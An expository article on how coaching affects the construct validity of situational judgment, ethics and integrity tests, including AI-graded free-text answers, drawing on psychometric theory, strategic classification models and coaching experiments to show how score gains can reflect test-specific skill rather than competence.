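# Coaching and Construct Validity in AI-Scored Tests of Professional Judgment

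## What a judgment test measures and how coaching can change its score

A test of professional judgment describes a difficult situation at work and asks the candidate what to do about it. Employers use these tests to choose staff, and medical schools and other university programs use them to choose students. AI systems have begun to mark the answers. When a job or a university place depends on the score, courses that promise to raise it tend to appear. A candidate's score may rise after a course because their judgment has improved or only because they know the test better, and it is rarely possible to tell which from the answers alone.

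*Situational judgment tests* (Whetzel and McDaniel, 2009) gives a typical dilemma. A project is due, your supervisor cares a great deal about the deadline, you may not make it, and nobody can help. The paper lists nine reactions, including asking for an extension, warning the supervisor, working as many hours as it takes, and quitting. Suppose that an examiner instead asks for a written paragraph, and an AI grader built on a language model marks it. One candidate learned in a weekend preparation course that strong answers name the people a delay would hurt, admit what the writer does not yet know, involve the supervisor early and end with a fallback plan. She writes a paragraph that does all of this and gets a high mark.

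She might do exactly what she wrote, or she might be someone who has hidden every late project of her career and will hide the next one. Her paragraph would be the same in both cases, and the grader has no other evidence.

The candidate is invented, but the parts of the example exist. Casper is a widely used admissions test with written and spoken answers, and its maker, Acuity Insights, says that only human raters score it. However, in *Using LLMs to identify features of personal and professional skills*, company researchers Walsh, Ivan and colleagues (2025) used language models to find signs of those skills in Casper answers, as groundwork for automated scoring. In hiring, the software company Cangrade (2026) has announced automatic scoring of video interviews.

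### The formats

Most of the research concerns the situational judgment test (SJT), which describes a work situation and asks what the candidate would or should do. In a fixed-response SJT, the candidate chooses among listed actions or rates each one, and a key determines the score. In *Effects of Organizationally Endorsed Coaching on Performance and Validity*, Stemig, Sackett and Lievens (2015) studied the Belgian medical entrance exam, which had 30 such questions about dealing with patients and a key that medical experts had agreed on. In an open-response SJT, such as Casper, candidates give answers in their own words. Casper candidates record some answers on video and type others, according to the University of Rochester's applicant guide, *Casper and PREview*.

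In an ethics essay, the candidate reads a longer case and argues for a decision, and the examiner marks the reasoning as well as the choice. In a simulation, the candidate performs a task, such as breaking bad news to an actor who plays a patient. Whetzel and McDaniel note that researchers have called SJTs "low-fidelity simulations" because they also try to recreate part of the job, but on paper.

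Judgment tests used open questions before they used lists of options. In 1873, a US civil service examination for trade-mark examiners described a bank that wanted protection for a device on its notes and asked the candidate what action to take. Lists of options made marking cheap and uniform. AI graders make it possible to return to free answers on a large scale, but candidates could then earn marks for their wording.

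### What the score should mean

A test's construct is the ability or quality it is meant to measure, such as sound ethical judgment at work. Construct validity is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of that construct. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, gave the idea its standard modern form. Messick (1995) argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores, not to the test itself. The same test can therefore yield trustworthy scores in a year when nobody has prepared for it and misleading scores three years later, after a coaching industry has grown up around it. For this reason, Messick treated validation as a continuing process.

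Messick named two main threats to construct validity. One is construct underrepresentation, which means that a test leaves out important parts of the construct. Nearly every written test of ethical reasoning has this fault to some degree, because candidates can tell from the question that there is a dilemma. At work, much of ethical judgment is noticing that a seemingly routine request raises an ethical problem. A candidate who would never have noticed the problem can still write a good answer once the examiner has pointed it out.

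Construct-irrelevant variance, the opposite fault, is variation in scores that comes from something other than the construct. A slow typist with excellent judgment loses marks on a timed ethics test, an effect Messick called construct-irrelevant difficulty. Construct-irrelevant easiness raises the scores of candidates who have rehearsed the dilemma on the test, or who know that answers with the phrase "I would speak to my colleague privately first" tend to do well.

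Messick acknowledged that deciding what counts as irrelevant takes an argument. For example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas is irrelevant if the construct is mathematical knowledge, but relevant if the construct is a broader mathematical power. Clear writing can likewise be relevant or irrelevant in a test of ethical judgment. A hospital may reasonably want doctors who can explain a hard decision to a frightened family, in which case fluency belongs in the score. Fluency matters much less for someone whose job is to stop an unsafe procedure.

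SJTs make the question harder still because an SJT is a testing method and can measure several constructs at once. Whetzel and McDaniel give the example of one option in the deadline dilemma, which is to update the supervisor and express concern. A respondent may favour it because of intelligence, conscientiousness, or both. Whetzel and McDaniel also report an average correlation of 0.31 between SJT scores and general cognitive ability, so most of the variation in scores has other causes. A judgment test score therefore reflects several constructs even before anyone takes a course, and a course can affect any of them.

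### Three ways a course can raise a score

Some writers on testing use "coaching" only for drill on the test's own content. *Policy Issues With Psychometric Implications* (Rosenfeld, Tannenbaum and Wesley, 1995) adopts Messick's broader definition, which covers any procedure undertaken to improve scores, whether it improves the skills the test measures, test-taking skills, or both. The broader definition is more useful for judgment tests because it leaves open whether a course teaches anything worthwhile.

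Messick (1981), in *Issues of Effectiveness and Equity in the Coaching Controversy*, distinguished three outcomes of coaching. One is a genuine improvement in the ability being tested. For example, a candidate works through twenty cases with an experienced colleague and starts to see whose interests she had been overlooking. She scores higher because her judgment has improved, and the score still measures the same skill.

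Coaching can also raise a score by making the test format familiar. A capable nurse who has never seen a timed, typed dilemma may freeze or spend half her time working out what the examiners want. An hour with sample questions fixes this. Her judgment has not changed, but her new score is more accurate because the old one was too low.

Messick's remaining outcome is artifice, the use of tricks and stratagems that raise a candidate's score above her ability. She learns which phrases earn marks and uses them whatever the situation, so anyone who reads her score as a measure of judgment will overrate her. This is well documented in English-language testing. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (2025) reproduces a memorised essay that fits almost any question once the blanks for the topic are filled in.

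Writing in 1981 about the SAT, the American college admission test, Messick thought artifice was only an incidental matter with professionally made tests. That may have been true of the SAT, whose questions then had fixed answers, but it does not automatically apply to free-text answers scored by a grader that responds to wording. Some types of fixed-answer question are also more open to artifice than others. Rosenfeld and colleagues single out verbal analogies, which people rarely meet outside a test, so practice with them probably helps with little else. They expect a licensing test to be less open to artifice if its makers have matched its content closely to the job.

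Genuine improvement can be narrow or broad. Hao, Baird and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Test Preparation on Performance of Large-Scale Educational Tests*, describe a four-part scheme from earlier research that separates gains in knowledge or skill specific to the tested material from gains in general ability. Someone who memorises her profession's rules on gifts will answer questions about gifts better, both on the test and at work, but this may not help her with a conflict of interest that the rules never mention.

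The weekend course in the deadline example is hard to classify because "Tell your supervisor early" both earns marks and is good advice. Stemig and colleagues discuss a theory that SJTs capture, among other things, people's beliefs about which behaviors work well in a job. A short course is unlikely to change anyone's personality or intelligence, but it could change those beliefs. If it does, the theory predicts better performance at work. If scores rise but performance does not improve, the course has changed something other than the construct, and the scores have lost part of their meaning. The decisive evidence is therefore transfer, meaning improvement that carries over from the test to work, which cannot be established by inspecting the answers.

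### Measuring gains and predictions

Tests have different scales, so researchers express gains in standard deviations. The standard deviation, or SD, measures how spread out a group's scores are. If four candidates score 3, 3, 7 and 7, their average is 5 and each score is 2 points from it, so the SD is 2. The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the SD. If four similar candidates average 6 after a course, the difference is 1 point and d is 0.5.

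In the Belgian data, candidates who had attended a free information session averaged 16.41 on the SJT, and those who had not averaged 14.65. With a within-group SD of about 3.4, this 1.76-point gap gives a d of 0.51. If scores were normally distributed, the average attender would score above roughly 70 percent of the non-attenders.

A coaching effect is the part of a gain that the preparation itself caused. Some of that 0.51 gap probably existed before the session, because the attenders had somewhat better school records and more educated parents. Comparing the same people before and after a course can also overstate the effect, because people tend to do better on a second attempt anyway. Rosenfeld and colleagues put the average gain from practice alone at about 0.20 SD. If retakers improve by 0.50 SD after a course, and similar retakers without one improve by 0.20, the coaching effect is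 0.30. For comparison, Hao and colleagues pooled 28 experimental and quasi-experimental studies of preparation for large educational tests and found an average effect of 0.26.

Predictive validity is the correlation between test scores and later performance in training or work. A correlation of 0 means that the scores don't help predict performance, and 1 means that performance rises in perfect step with them. Among 154 of the Belgian candidates who went on to medical school, the SJT correlated at 0.169 with grades in courses on interpersonal skills. A student one SD above average on the test could expect grades about 0.17 SD above average. That is a weak forecast for an individual, but it can still be useful across thousands of applicants. Most low scorers had been turned away and had no grades to compare, so 0.169 somewhat understates the test's predictive validity. A standard correction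 raises it to 0.203.

A correlation depends on the order and spacing of scores, not their overall level. If every candidate gained five unearned points, the test's predictive validity would not change, although every score would be too high. Whether that matters depends on how the examiners use the scores.

### Ranking applicants and certifying against a pass mark

Some tests rank applicants against each other. A medical school with 300 places takes the best 300 applicants, so a score matters only in comparison with the others. For Casper, for example, Acuity Insights converts the raters' marks into each applicant's standing relative to the rest of the pool. Other tests certify competence. A licensing board sets a pass mark, and everyone who reaches it counts as competent and gets the licence.

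Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that 31 percent of candidates would succeed without coaching. Suppose also that a course raises scores by 0.26 SD, the average that Hao and colleagues found, and that none of the gain reflects better judgment. If everyone takes the course, a ranked test with fixed places admits the same people as before. If a random half takes it, about 35 percent of the coached candidates get in and 26 percent of the uncoached, though the two groups are equally able. In a ranked test, then, coaching is unfair to the applicants who don't get it. Free coaching for everyone, which Stemig and colleagues recommend, is a sensible remedy.

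The same remedy, having everyone take the course, makes the problem worse when the test has a pass mark. The pass rate rises from 31 to about 41 percent, and nearly a quarter of the certificates go to people who would have failed without the course and are no better at the job. Applicants don't have much reason to complain, because none of them loses a place to a rival, but this harms the people who later rely on the certificate.

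Lloyd Bond's *Coaching and Test Validity* (Carnegie Foundation, 2007) describes three ways a coached borderline candidate can go from failing to passing. A candidate who has truly improved moves from a valid rejection to a valid acceptance, and one who had been held back by nerves moves from a false rejection to a valid acceptance. A candidate who has learned only test-taking tricks moves from a valid rejection to a false acceptance. An examiner who sees all three scores rise from 56 to 63 against a pass mark of 60 cannot tell the candidates apart. Bond noted a conspicuous lack of research on how often each move occurs. Twelve years earlier, Rosenfeld and colleagues had similarly complained that nobody had tested whether practice gains on licensing tests were large enough for retakers to pass.

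A certification exam for overseers, the people assigned to monitor an AI system in use and to question, override or stop it, would be a pass-mark test of this kind. A false acceptance would give that job to someone who can write well about when to stop the system but may not stop it when necessary.

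## Formal theory: when a higher score means a better candidate

Bond's three borderline candidates look alike to the examiner because a score is one number with several sources. It can be written as a sum:

X = C + T + E

X is the score, and C is competence, the part of the score that comes from the construct. T is test-specific skill, meaning anything that helps on this test but not at work, such as knowing the format or the phrases a grader scores highly. E is error, such as the effect of a bad night's sleep or a lucky question. The candidate whose judgment improved gained seven points of C, and the one who learned tricks gained seven points of T. The nervous candidate also gained T, but she had started with far less of it than everyone else, so the gain brought her closer to the score she deserved for her competence.

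Classical test theory, the standard mathematics of test scores since the early twentieth century, treats a score as a true score plus an error. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI systems, the error is usually assumed to average zero and to be independent of the true score. A person's mean score over many equivalent sittings therefore converges on the true score. But the true score is what a person would average on this particular test, so it includes both C and T, and averaging over more sittings removes luck but not tricks.

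For the same reason, a test's consistency doesn't show how large T is. In *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026), ability accounts for about 75 percent of the variance in a class's exam scores, so two exams should correlate at about 0.75. Suppose two sittings of a judgment test also correlate at 0.75. The correlation would be the same whether competence accounted for all 75 percent of the variance or for 45 percent, with a stable knack for the test accounting for the other 30.

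A candidate preparing for the test has limited time to divide between C and T. In *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026) call an action "improvement" if it raises both the features an evaluator sees and the true attributes behind them, and "gaming" if it raises only the features. Earlier computer science research, beginning with work such as *Strategic Classification* (2015), mostly treated every response to a scoring rule as gaming. That approach doesn't work for judgment tests, because examiners want candidates to do some kinds of preparation.

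### When a scoring rule can induce real effort

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?*, asked when an evaluator can get people to choose the useful kind of preparation. In their model, a person has a fixed amount of effort to divide among several actions. The evaluator sees only the features those actions produce, such as a test mark. The evaluator announces a rule that turns the features into a final score, and the person divides the effort to make that score as high as possible.

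Their example is a class with a test and homework. A student can study, which helps with both, cheat on the test, or copy the homework from the internet. Suppose that an hour of studying adds 2 units to the test and 2 to the homework, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test alone and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework alone. Cheating or copying is the faster way to raise either mark by itself, but matching an hour of studying on both takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 of copying, or 80 minutes in all. Studying is therefore the better choice, provided the teacher weights the two marks sensibly. If they count equally and marks rise in proportion to effort, an hour of studying adds 2 to the grade and an hour of cheating adds 1.5. If the test counts for 80 percent, studying still adds 2 but cheating adds 2.4, so the student cheats.

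If cheating and copying add 5 units an hour instead of 3, no weighting will make the student study. The student can replace an hour of studying with 48 minutes of cheating and copying, then use the other 12 minutes to raise the grade further.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this exchange rate also determines whether a scoring rule can induce the desired effort in the general case. If people can replace that effort with a smaller amount of other effort without scoring lower on any feature, no rule that rewards better features can induce it. Otherwise, some weighted sum of the features can.

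If an hour spent memorising stock phrases raises the single mark on an AI-graded essay more than an hour spent working through cases, the candidate will memorise phrases, and applying a more elaborate formula to the same mark won't change that. The examiner has to give the phrases less credit or add other evidence, such as a conversation about the case, where practice with cases would help and memorised phrases would not. The obvious alternative is to keep the marking criteria secret, but Kleinberg and Raghavan doubt that this is robust, because people can learn about a process from its decisions, and insiders learn about it before outsiders do.

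The result assumes that the evaluator knows how much each kind of effort raises each feature. A teacher may have a fair idea of this, but the designer of a new judgment test probably doesn't. Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume that people choose optimally and that a better performance always brings more reward, but someone safely above a pass mark gains nothing from another point. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) therefore models people who want only to pass with reasonably high probability and who may not fully understand the rule.

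In two models, a pass mark tempts some people to game a test they could have passed honestly. In one version of *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), a person faces the same threshold repeatedly, her skill decays between attempts, and passing one attempt helps her on the next. When the threshold is low, she improves too little or not at all, and covers the remaining gap by gaming, which takes less effort. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) describes people who could be certain of passing if they improved, but who prefer an easier manipulation that might not work.

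### Gaming and improvement as a question of cause

Kleinberg and Raghavan take as given which kinds of effort are worthwhile. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, asked what an evaluator must know to identify them. Their example is a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants notice and contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the company has encouraged improvement. If good engineers just tend to contribute more, the extra contributions don't improve anyone's skill. The company's old records would show the same correlation between contributions and skill in either case.

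Judgment tests have the same problem. Suppose that people who name everyone affected by a decision turn out to be better managers. Practice in naming the people affected may build a habit of thinking about them, or naming them may just be something thoughtful people already do. A course that teaches candidates to do it raises C in the first case and T in the second.

Miller and colleagues define the improvement caused by a rule as the average change in true quality once people have adapted to the rule. The rule incentivizes improvement if this change is above zero, and gaming otherwise. A rule that rewards only a symptom of the quality, rather than a cause, can still lead to improvement if the easiest way to produce the symptom is to acquire the quality as well. For example, someone might find it easier to write convincingly about consulting colleagues after a month of consulting them.

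Their main theorem is that anyone who can reliably design rules that lead to improvement can also determine the direction of causation. The proof takes two variables linked in an unknown direction and asks for a rule that would improve the second when people can change only the first. If such a rule exists, the first variable causes the second, and otherwise the second causes the first. Repeating this for every linked pair recovers all the causal directions, which is not possible in general from observational data alone. Designing a good rule therefore requires solving a causal problem, even if the designer does not realize it.

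The theorem assumes that wherever one thing causes another, some change in the cause raises the effect on average, and that people respond to the rule roughly optimally. Miller and colleagues note that it doesn't prove good incentives are impossible. Experiments can supply the causal knowledge needed to design them. An examiner may therefore be unable to tell whether a course works from years of data on scores and job performance, but might find out by assigning the course at random.

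Their definition of improvement is a weak standard for certification, though. A course that raised scores by half an SD and competence by a twentieth of an SD would count as an improvement, since the average change in quality is positive. Yet most of the people it moved above the pass mark would have passed because of the test-specific part of their gain.

### When candidates differ in their ability to game

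So far the candidate has been a typical one. In *Muddled Information*, the economists Frankel and Kartik (2019) let people differ in two ways. Each person has a natural action, what she would do if nobody were judging her, and a gaming ability, which determines how easily she can do better than that. As the stakes rise, what she actually does reveals more about her gaming ability and less about her natural action.

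Their follow-up, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), puts this in a simple equation:

x = η + mβγ

Here x is the observed score, η is the natural action and γ is the gaming ability. The weight β is how strongly the decision depends on the score, and m is how easy the score is to manipulate. One of the paper's examples is a college that admits students by test score, where γ is skill at "studying to the test" or access to help with it.

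Gaming makes scores less informative because gaming ability, γ, varies between candidates. If everyone has the same γ, every score rises by the same amount, and the natural action, η, can still be recovered exactly from the score, however high the stakes. If γ varies as much as η, the two are uncorrelated, and m and β equal 1, then half the variance in scores comes from differences in gaming ability, and the correlation between score and natural action falls from 1 to 0.71.

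Frankel and Kartik also follow what the college does next. It finds that an extra point on the test now signals only half a point of natural action, so it reduces the weight. Applicants then game less, the score becomes more informative, and the college raises the weight again. With these numbers the weight settles at about 0.68. But the college would do better to commit to 0.59, because the benefit of less gaming outweighs the information lost. The average squared error is 0.29 at a weight of 0.59, 0.32 at 0.68, and 1 if the college ignores the score. The gain from commitment is modest here, and keeping to 0.59 takes some discipline, since the data would then seem to justify a weight of 0.74.

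The model assumes that the decision varies smoothly with the score. A pass mark does not allow this, so the practical equivalent for a licensing board would be to rely less on the exam and more on other evidence. The model also assumes that the college values only the natural action. Frankel and Kartik note that the ability to study for a test may go with better performance later, and that their result can reverse if the college cares enough about that ability.

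There is some evidence that this happens. In *Stakes and Signals*, Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024) studied Brazil's national school exam, which began as a measure of school quality and became an entrance exam as federal universities adopted it. Adoption happened at different times in different states, so they could compare similar students taking the same exam at low and high stakes. Raising the stakes widened the gap in average scores between private and public school students by about 10 percent, with the largest effect at schools with test-oriented curricula. But the scores' correlations with staying in college and graduating also rose by roughly 10 to 30 percent. Private school students had improved across a wide range of skills that the curriculum was meant to teach.

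So preparation both widened inequality and improved the signal. However, the Brazilian exam has 180 questions on school subjects plus an essay, and preparing for it is mostly studying. Preparing for a dozen dilemmas may be quite different.

The natural action also differs from competence. A fluent writer with poor judgment has a high natural action on an essay test even without coaching, so a test could measure natural actions perfectly and still fail to measure judgment.

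### What coaching does to a pass mark

An example shows how these factors affect certification. Suppose that uncoached scores follow a bell curve with an SD of 1 and correlate at 0.80 with competence, and that the pass mark is 0.5 SD above the mean. Suppose also that coaching raises a candidate's score by 0.5 SD, entirely by building test-specific skill.

Without coaching, 30.9 percent of candidates pass, and their competence averages 0.91 SD above the mean. With coaching, 50 percent pass, and their average is only 0.64 SD above the mean. The average is lower because it now includes the 19 in every hundred candidates who would have failed without the course, whose competence averages just 0.20 SD above the mean.

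| Who is coached | Pass mark | Correlation with competence | Pass rate | Average competence of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.50 | 0.80 | 30.9% | 0.91 |
| A random half | 0.50 | 0.78 | 40.4% | 0.74 |
| Everyone | 0.50 | 0.80 | 50.0% | 0.64 |
| Everyone | 1.00 | 0.80 | 30.9% | 0.91 |
| A random half | 0.77 | 0.78 | 30.9% | 0.89 |

Coaching barely changes the correlation. When everyone takes the course, the correlation stays at exactly 0.80 because every score rises by the same amount. When a random half takes it, coaching adds a little spread unrelated to competence, and the correlation falls to 0.78. A validity study would probably not detect that drop, because with 154 people, the number that Stemig and colleagues could follow into medical school, sampling error alone typically moves a correlation of 0.80 by about 0.03.

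The unchanged correlation of 0.80 is reassuring for a body that ranks applicants, because the same people still get in. A body that certifies against a fixed mark needs to know how competent the people just above the mark are, which the correlation doesn't measure. It could conclude from the same 0.80 that the exam works as well as ever, even though its certificates now mean much less.

A correlation of 0.80 is also a generous assumption. If it were 0.20, about the correlation between the Belgian SJT and grades in interpersonal skills, candidates who pass would average 0.23 SD above the mean without coaching and 0.16 SD with it. Coaching would lower the average by only 0.07 SD, because a weak test selects candidates who are only slightly better than average to begin with.

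### Resetting the pass mark

If coaching helps every candidate equally, the board can fully offset it by raising the pass mark. For example, when every candidate has gained 0.5 SD of test-specific skill, moving the mark from 0.5 to 1.0 restores the old pass rate and the average competence of those who pass, because the same people pass as before.

Resetting the pass mark works less well when coaching is uneven. If half the candidates are coached, a mark of about 0.77 restores the pass rate of 30.9 percent, and the average competence of those who pass recovers to 0.89, so the certificate is almost as useful as before to the people who rely on it. But only 22 percent of the uncoached candidates now pass, against 40 percent of the coached, although the two groups are equally competent. More than a quarter of the uncoached candidates who would have passed at the old mark now fail. Among candidates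 who score exactly at the new mark, expected competence is 0.61 SD above the mean for the uncoached and 0.21 for the coached, so uncoached candidates are held to a higher standard. Free coaching for everyone would make the reset fair again, but only if it helped everyone equally. Candidates who differ in gaming ability, as Frankel and Kartik assume, will benefit unequally from the same course.

Resetting the mark also fails when competence has changed. Suppose the course teaches the judgment the board wants candidates to learn, and the whole 0.5 SD gain in scores comes from C. The board sees the same rise in the average score as before. If it raises the mark to 1.0, it fails 38 percent of the candidates who would have passed at the old mark. The competence of these failed candidates averages 0.82 SD above the old mean, nearly as high as the average among those who passed before the course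 existed.

A board that adjusts the mark every year to keep the pass rate steady makes this mistake whenever candidates improve. Its certificate also now shows only that the holder did better than 69 percent of that year's candidates, not that they met a standard. To reset the mark correctly, the board has to know how much of the gain is T, and for which candidates.

### The size of the test-specific part

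Theory cannot supply that figure. The 0.5 SD of pure test-specific skill and the 0.80 in the example are both assumptions. Kleinberg and Raghavan need the exchange rates between kinds of effort before they can say which rule will work, and Frankel and Kartik need the spread of gaming ability. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) criticises earlier models for relying on domain knowledge, often unavailable in practice, to separate improvement from manipulation. Its own model allows both without sorting the features in advance, but applying it to a real exam would still require data on how often a change in a candidate's answers goes with a real change in the candidate.

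Measured coaching effects do not fill the gap by themselves either. Hao and colleagues found an average gain of 0.26 SD, but that gain is in X. The share of it that is competence rather than artifice could range from nearly all to almost none, depending on the exam, and separating the two requires a measure of the candidate that the course did not teach to.

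## Experiments that coach people and compare their scores

An experiment can show whether a course caused a gain in test scores. The researcher divides volunteers at random into two groups, coaches one, and then gives everyone the test. Random division makes the groups alike on average in ability, schooling and ambition, so any gap in their scores comes from the course or from chance. Most coaching experiments measure only test scores, but another measure is needed to tell whether the course improved competence or only test-specific skill.

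### School and admissions tests

Most of the experimental evidence concerns school and admissions tests. Hao and colleagues' average effect of 0.26 SD comes from 28 studies, selected from 5,629 records. Each study had a control group that started at the same level as the coached group, and each measured the result with an established large-scale test. Twelve studies covered college admission tests such as the SAT, eleven covered English tests such as IELTS, and none covered a judgment test. An instructor led the preparation in all but one of the 28.

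The 95 percent interval for the average effect runs from 0.10 to 0.42, so preparation almost certainly raises scores on average. Hao and colleagues estimated that the true effects of individual programs vary much more widely, with an SD of 0.37. If those effects follow a bell curve, about one program in four has no effect or lowers scores. In a quarter of the comparisons, however, the control group prepared in a different way, so a zero or negative effect there means only that the program worked no better than the other preparation.

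The table compares programs that had a particular feature with programs that lacked it.

| Feature of the preparation | Average gain with it (SD) | Average gain without it (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons in test-taking skills | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| A commercial workbook | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Help with motivation, anxiety and finding support | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Sample questions | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| A timed practice test | 0.19 | 0.29 |

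The gaps in the top three rows were statistically significant, though the gap for motivation and anxiety was no longer significant when Hao and colleagues kept only the most rigorous studies. Gains also depended on how closely a program followed the test. Programs that drilled the tested content gained 0.32, programs that taught the same subject without drilling gained 0.33, and programs that tried to build general skills gained nothing (−0.04). The number of hours made no detectable difference.

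This pattern suggests that a good part of the average gain is specific to the test, since lessons in guessing, eliminating wrong answers and managing time raise scores without teaching the subject. But these comparisons are between studies, and nobody randomly assigned which courses included workbooks or test-taking lessons. Courses with workbooks may also have had better teachers, for example.

The weak result for practice tests is surprising, because people who retake a test usually improve. Hao and colleagues point out that most evidence for retest gains comes from tests of cognitive ability, and that the gains are largest when the questions are identical. One older review put the gains at 0.42 SD with identical questions and 0.23 SD with new ones. Real exams rarely repeat their questions, and a practice test does not teach missing knowledge. The design of some experiments may also contribute.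 Their control groups took a pretest, which is itself a practice test, so the comparison measures only the effect of further practice.

Students who had already seen the test or prepared for it gained 0.69 SD from courses, while newcomers gained 0.06 SD. If courses worked mainly by making the format familiar, newcomers should have gained more. However, only four studies involved experienced students.

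Four of the 28 studies also gave students a different test of a similar skill. For example, one team checked whether an IELTS course raised scores on another English test, and another checked whether coaching for SAT-style essays improved personal statements and letters of complaint. The average gain on these other tests was 0.06 SD, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken at face value, less than a quarter of the average gain on the coached tests carried over. With only four studies, the estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of about 0.2 SD. But this is the most direct experimental evidence on transfer, and it suggests that most of a typical gain doesn't carry over to other tests of similar skills.

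Admission tests seem harder to coach than other tests. The average gain on them was 0.14 SD, which is not clearly different from zero, compared with 0.41 SD on other tests. The What Works Clearinghouse (2016), a US government service that reviews education studies, gave its top rating to a randomized SAT trial by McClain, *The impact of computer-assisted coaching* (1999). McClain assigned 60 seniors at a Maryland high school to one of two computer coaching programs or to their normal classes. The coached students spent 26 hours on the programs over nine weeks. The two coached groups averaged 765 and 756 on the final SAT, and the control group averaged 766. With about 20 students in each group, the trial could easily have missed a true gain of 0.26 SD. Surveys of SAT takers also point to small gains, but those students chose their own preparation.

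### Tests of judgment

Cullen, Sackett and Lievens (2006), in *Threats to the operational use of situational judgment tests*, developed strategies for raising scores on two SJTs that were candidates for use in US college admissions. They taught the strategies to undergraduates by video, as a test-preparation company might. Whetzel and McDaniel, who give the fuller of the two accounts of the experiment, report that it involved 395 students, with a test before and after and an uncoached control group.

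Coaching raised scores on the College Student Questionnaire by 0.24 SD relative to the control group. On the Situational Judgment Inventory, coached students scored 0.22 SD lower than the control group.

The likely reason is that the tests rewarded different kinds of rules. On the questionnaire, three pieces of advice helped a lot: be organised, take responsibility and confront problems. The strategies for the inventory depended on the situation and came with qualifications. Students said these took more effort to learn, and students with higher ACT scores (the ACT is another US college admission test) used them better. Students who only partly learned these complicated rules seem to have done worse than they would have without them.

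If an AI grader of free-text answers gives credit in every dilemma for naming the people affected, consulting someone and offering a fallback plan, it is more like the questionnaire than the inventory, because the same few moves earn credit each time. It would be harder to coach people for a grader that rewarded consulting a colleague in one case and penalised it in another, where the colleague was the problem.

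Cullen and colleagues also found that coaching did not change how well the tests predicted first-year college grades. This is weak reassurance, because 395 students are too few to reliably detect a 0.1 drop in a correlation, and grades are a poor measure of judgment.

People can raise their scores without a coach if they are motivated enough. In a thesis experiment, Ramsay found that motivation and coaching both predicted scores on an SJT and on a biodata test, which asks about a person's past experiences. Whetzel and McDaniel describe a 2005 experiment by Peeters and Lievens in which 153 students tried to fake a good result on an SJT and 138 answered honestly. The fakers scored 0.89 SD higher and made up about three-quarters of the top quarter of scorers. Scores correlated with grades at 0.33 among the honest students but only 0.09 among the fakers, which suggests that the fakers differed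 in gaming ability, as Frankel and Kartik assume.

The questions in that experiment asked what students would do. Asking what a person should do leaves less room for pretence, because a candidate either knows the recommended answer or does not. The change may only reduce faking, though. *Faking on a situational judgment test in a medical school selection setting* (De Leng, Stegers-Jager and colleagues, 2019) lists a 2017 experiment in which faking raised "would do" scores by 0.92 SD and "should do" scores by 0.71 SD. Even when it works, the change turns the test into one of knowledge, and the candidate who hides her late projects knows that she should report them.

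### Tests of honesty

Employers use integrity tests to predict theft and other misconduct. Overt tests contain direct questions about misconduct, such as whether an employee who takes small items should be fired. Covert tests, also called personality-based tests, measure honesty indirectly through general questions about habits and temperament.

*The Susceptibility of Overt and Covert Integrity Tests to Coaching and Faking* (1996) describes an experiment in which everyone took an overt integrity test, a covert integrity test and an intelligence test. Some people took the tests without special instructions, and others were told to fake good. The remaining groups were coached for the overt test, the covert test or both. The coaching gave them simple rules for answering and advice on avoiding detection by the scales that flag implausibly virtuous answers. Coaching raised scores on the overt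 test well above what faking alone achieved, but neither coaching nor faking raised scores on the covert test.

In Alliger and Dwight's (2000) meta-analysis of integrity tests, coaching raised scores by 1.32 SD on overt tests and 0.36 SD on personality-based tests. If 31 percent of applicants would pass either type of test uncoached, and coaching raised everyone's score by these amounts, 79 percent would pass the overt test and 44 percent would pass the personality-based test.

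These results come closer than most to measuring test-specific skill alone. A few rules about answering questions are very unlikely to have made anyone more honest, so nearly all of the 1.32 must reflect skill at taking the test.

In the 1996 experiment, scores also tended to correlate with intelligence among people who were faking or had been coached. Their scores partly reflected how well they could apply the rules. An employer who hired on those scores would tend to select intelligent people but learn little about whether they steal.

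### Why avoiding extreme ratings works

Cullen and colleagues found a much larger weakness in the College Student Questionnaire than the one their course had exploited. Students rated each action on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers then changed every 1 or 2 to a 3 and every 6 or 7 to a 5. According to Whetzel and McDaniel, this raised scores by 1.57 SD. If every candidate gained that much on a test with a 31 percent pass rate, 86 percent would pass, without having to think differently about any of the dilemmas.

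The cause is the scoring method. Most rating SJTs deduct marks according to how far a candidate's rating is from a panel's average. These averages rarely fall at the ends of the scale. An action averages 7 only if every expert gives it a 7, and if half choose 7 and half choose 4, it averages 5.5.

Suppose a question has one good action with a panel average of 5.5 and one bad action with an average of 2.5, and the penalty is the sum of the squared distances between the candidate's ratings and those averages. A candidate who can tell which action is good but uses the ends of the scale rates them 7 and 1. Each rating is 1.5 points from the panel average, so her penalty is 2.25 + 2.25 = 4.5.

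| Candidate | Ratings of the good and bad action | Penalty | Ratings after the tip | Penalty after the tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges both correctly, uses the ends | 7 and 1 | 4.5 | 5 and 3 | 0.5 |
| Has them the wrong way round | 1 and 7 | 40.5 | 3 and 5 | 12.5 |
| Rates everything 4 | 4 and 4 | 4.5 | 4 and 4 | 4.5 |

The tip helps the candidates with the worst judgment the most. The candidate who prefers the bad action still prefers it, but she loses 28 fewer points. The candidate who rates everything a 4 expresses no opinion, yet she scores as well as the one who gave correct, emphatic ratings.

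The general rule is short. If a candidate's ratings have the same average as the panel's, her mean penalty is

s² + k² − 2rsk

where s is the SD of her ratings, k is the SD of the panel's averages, and r is the correlation between the two. The penalty is smallest when s equals r times k. In other words, the less a candidate's opinions agree with the panel's, the closer to the middle she should place them.

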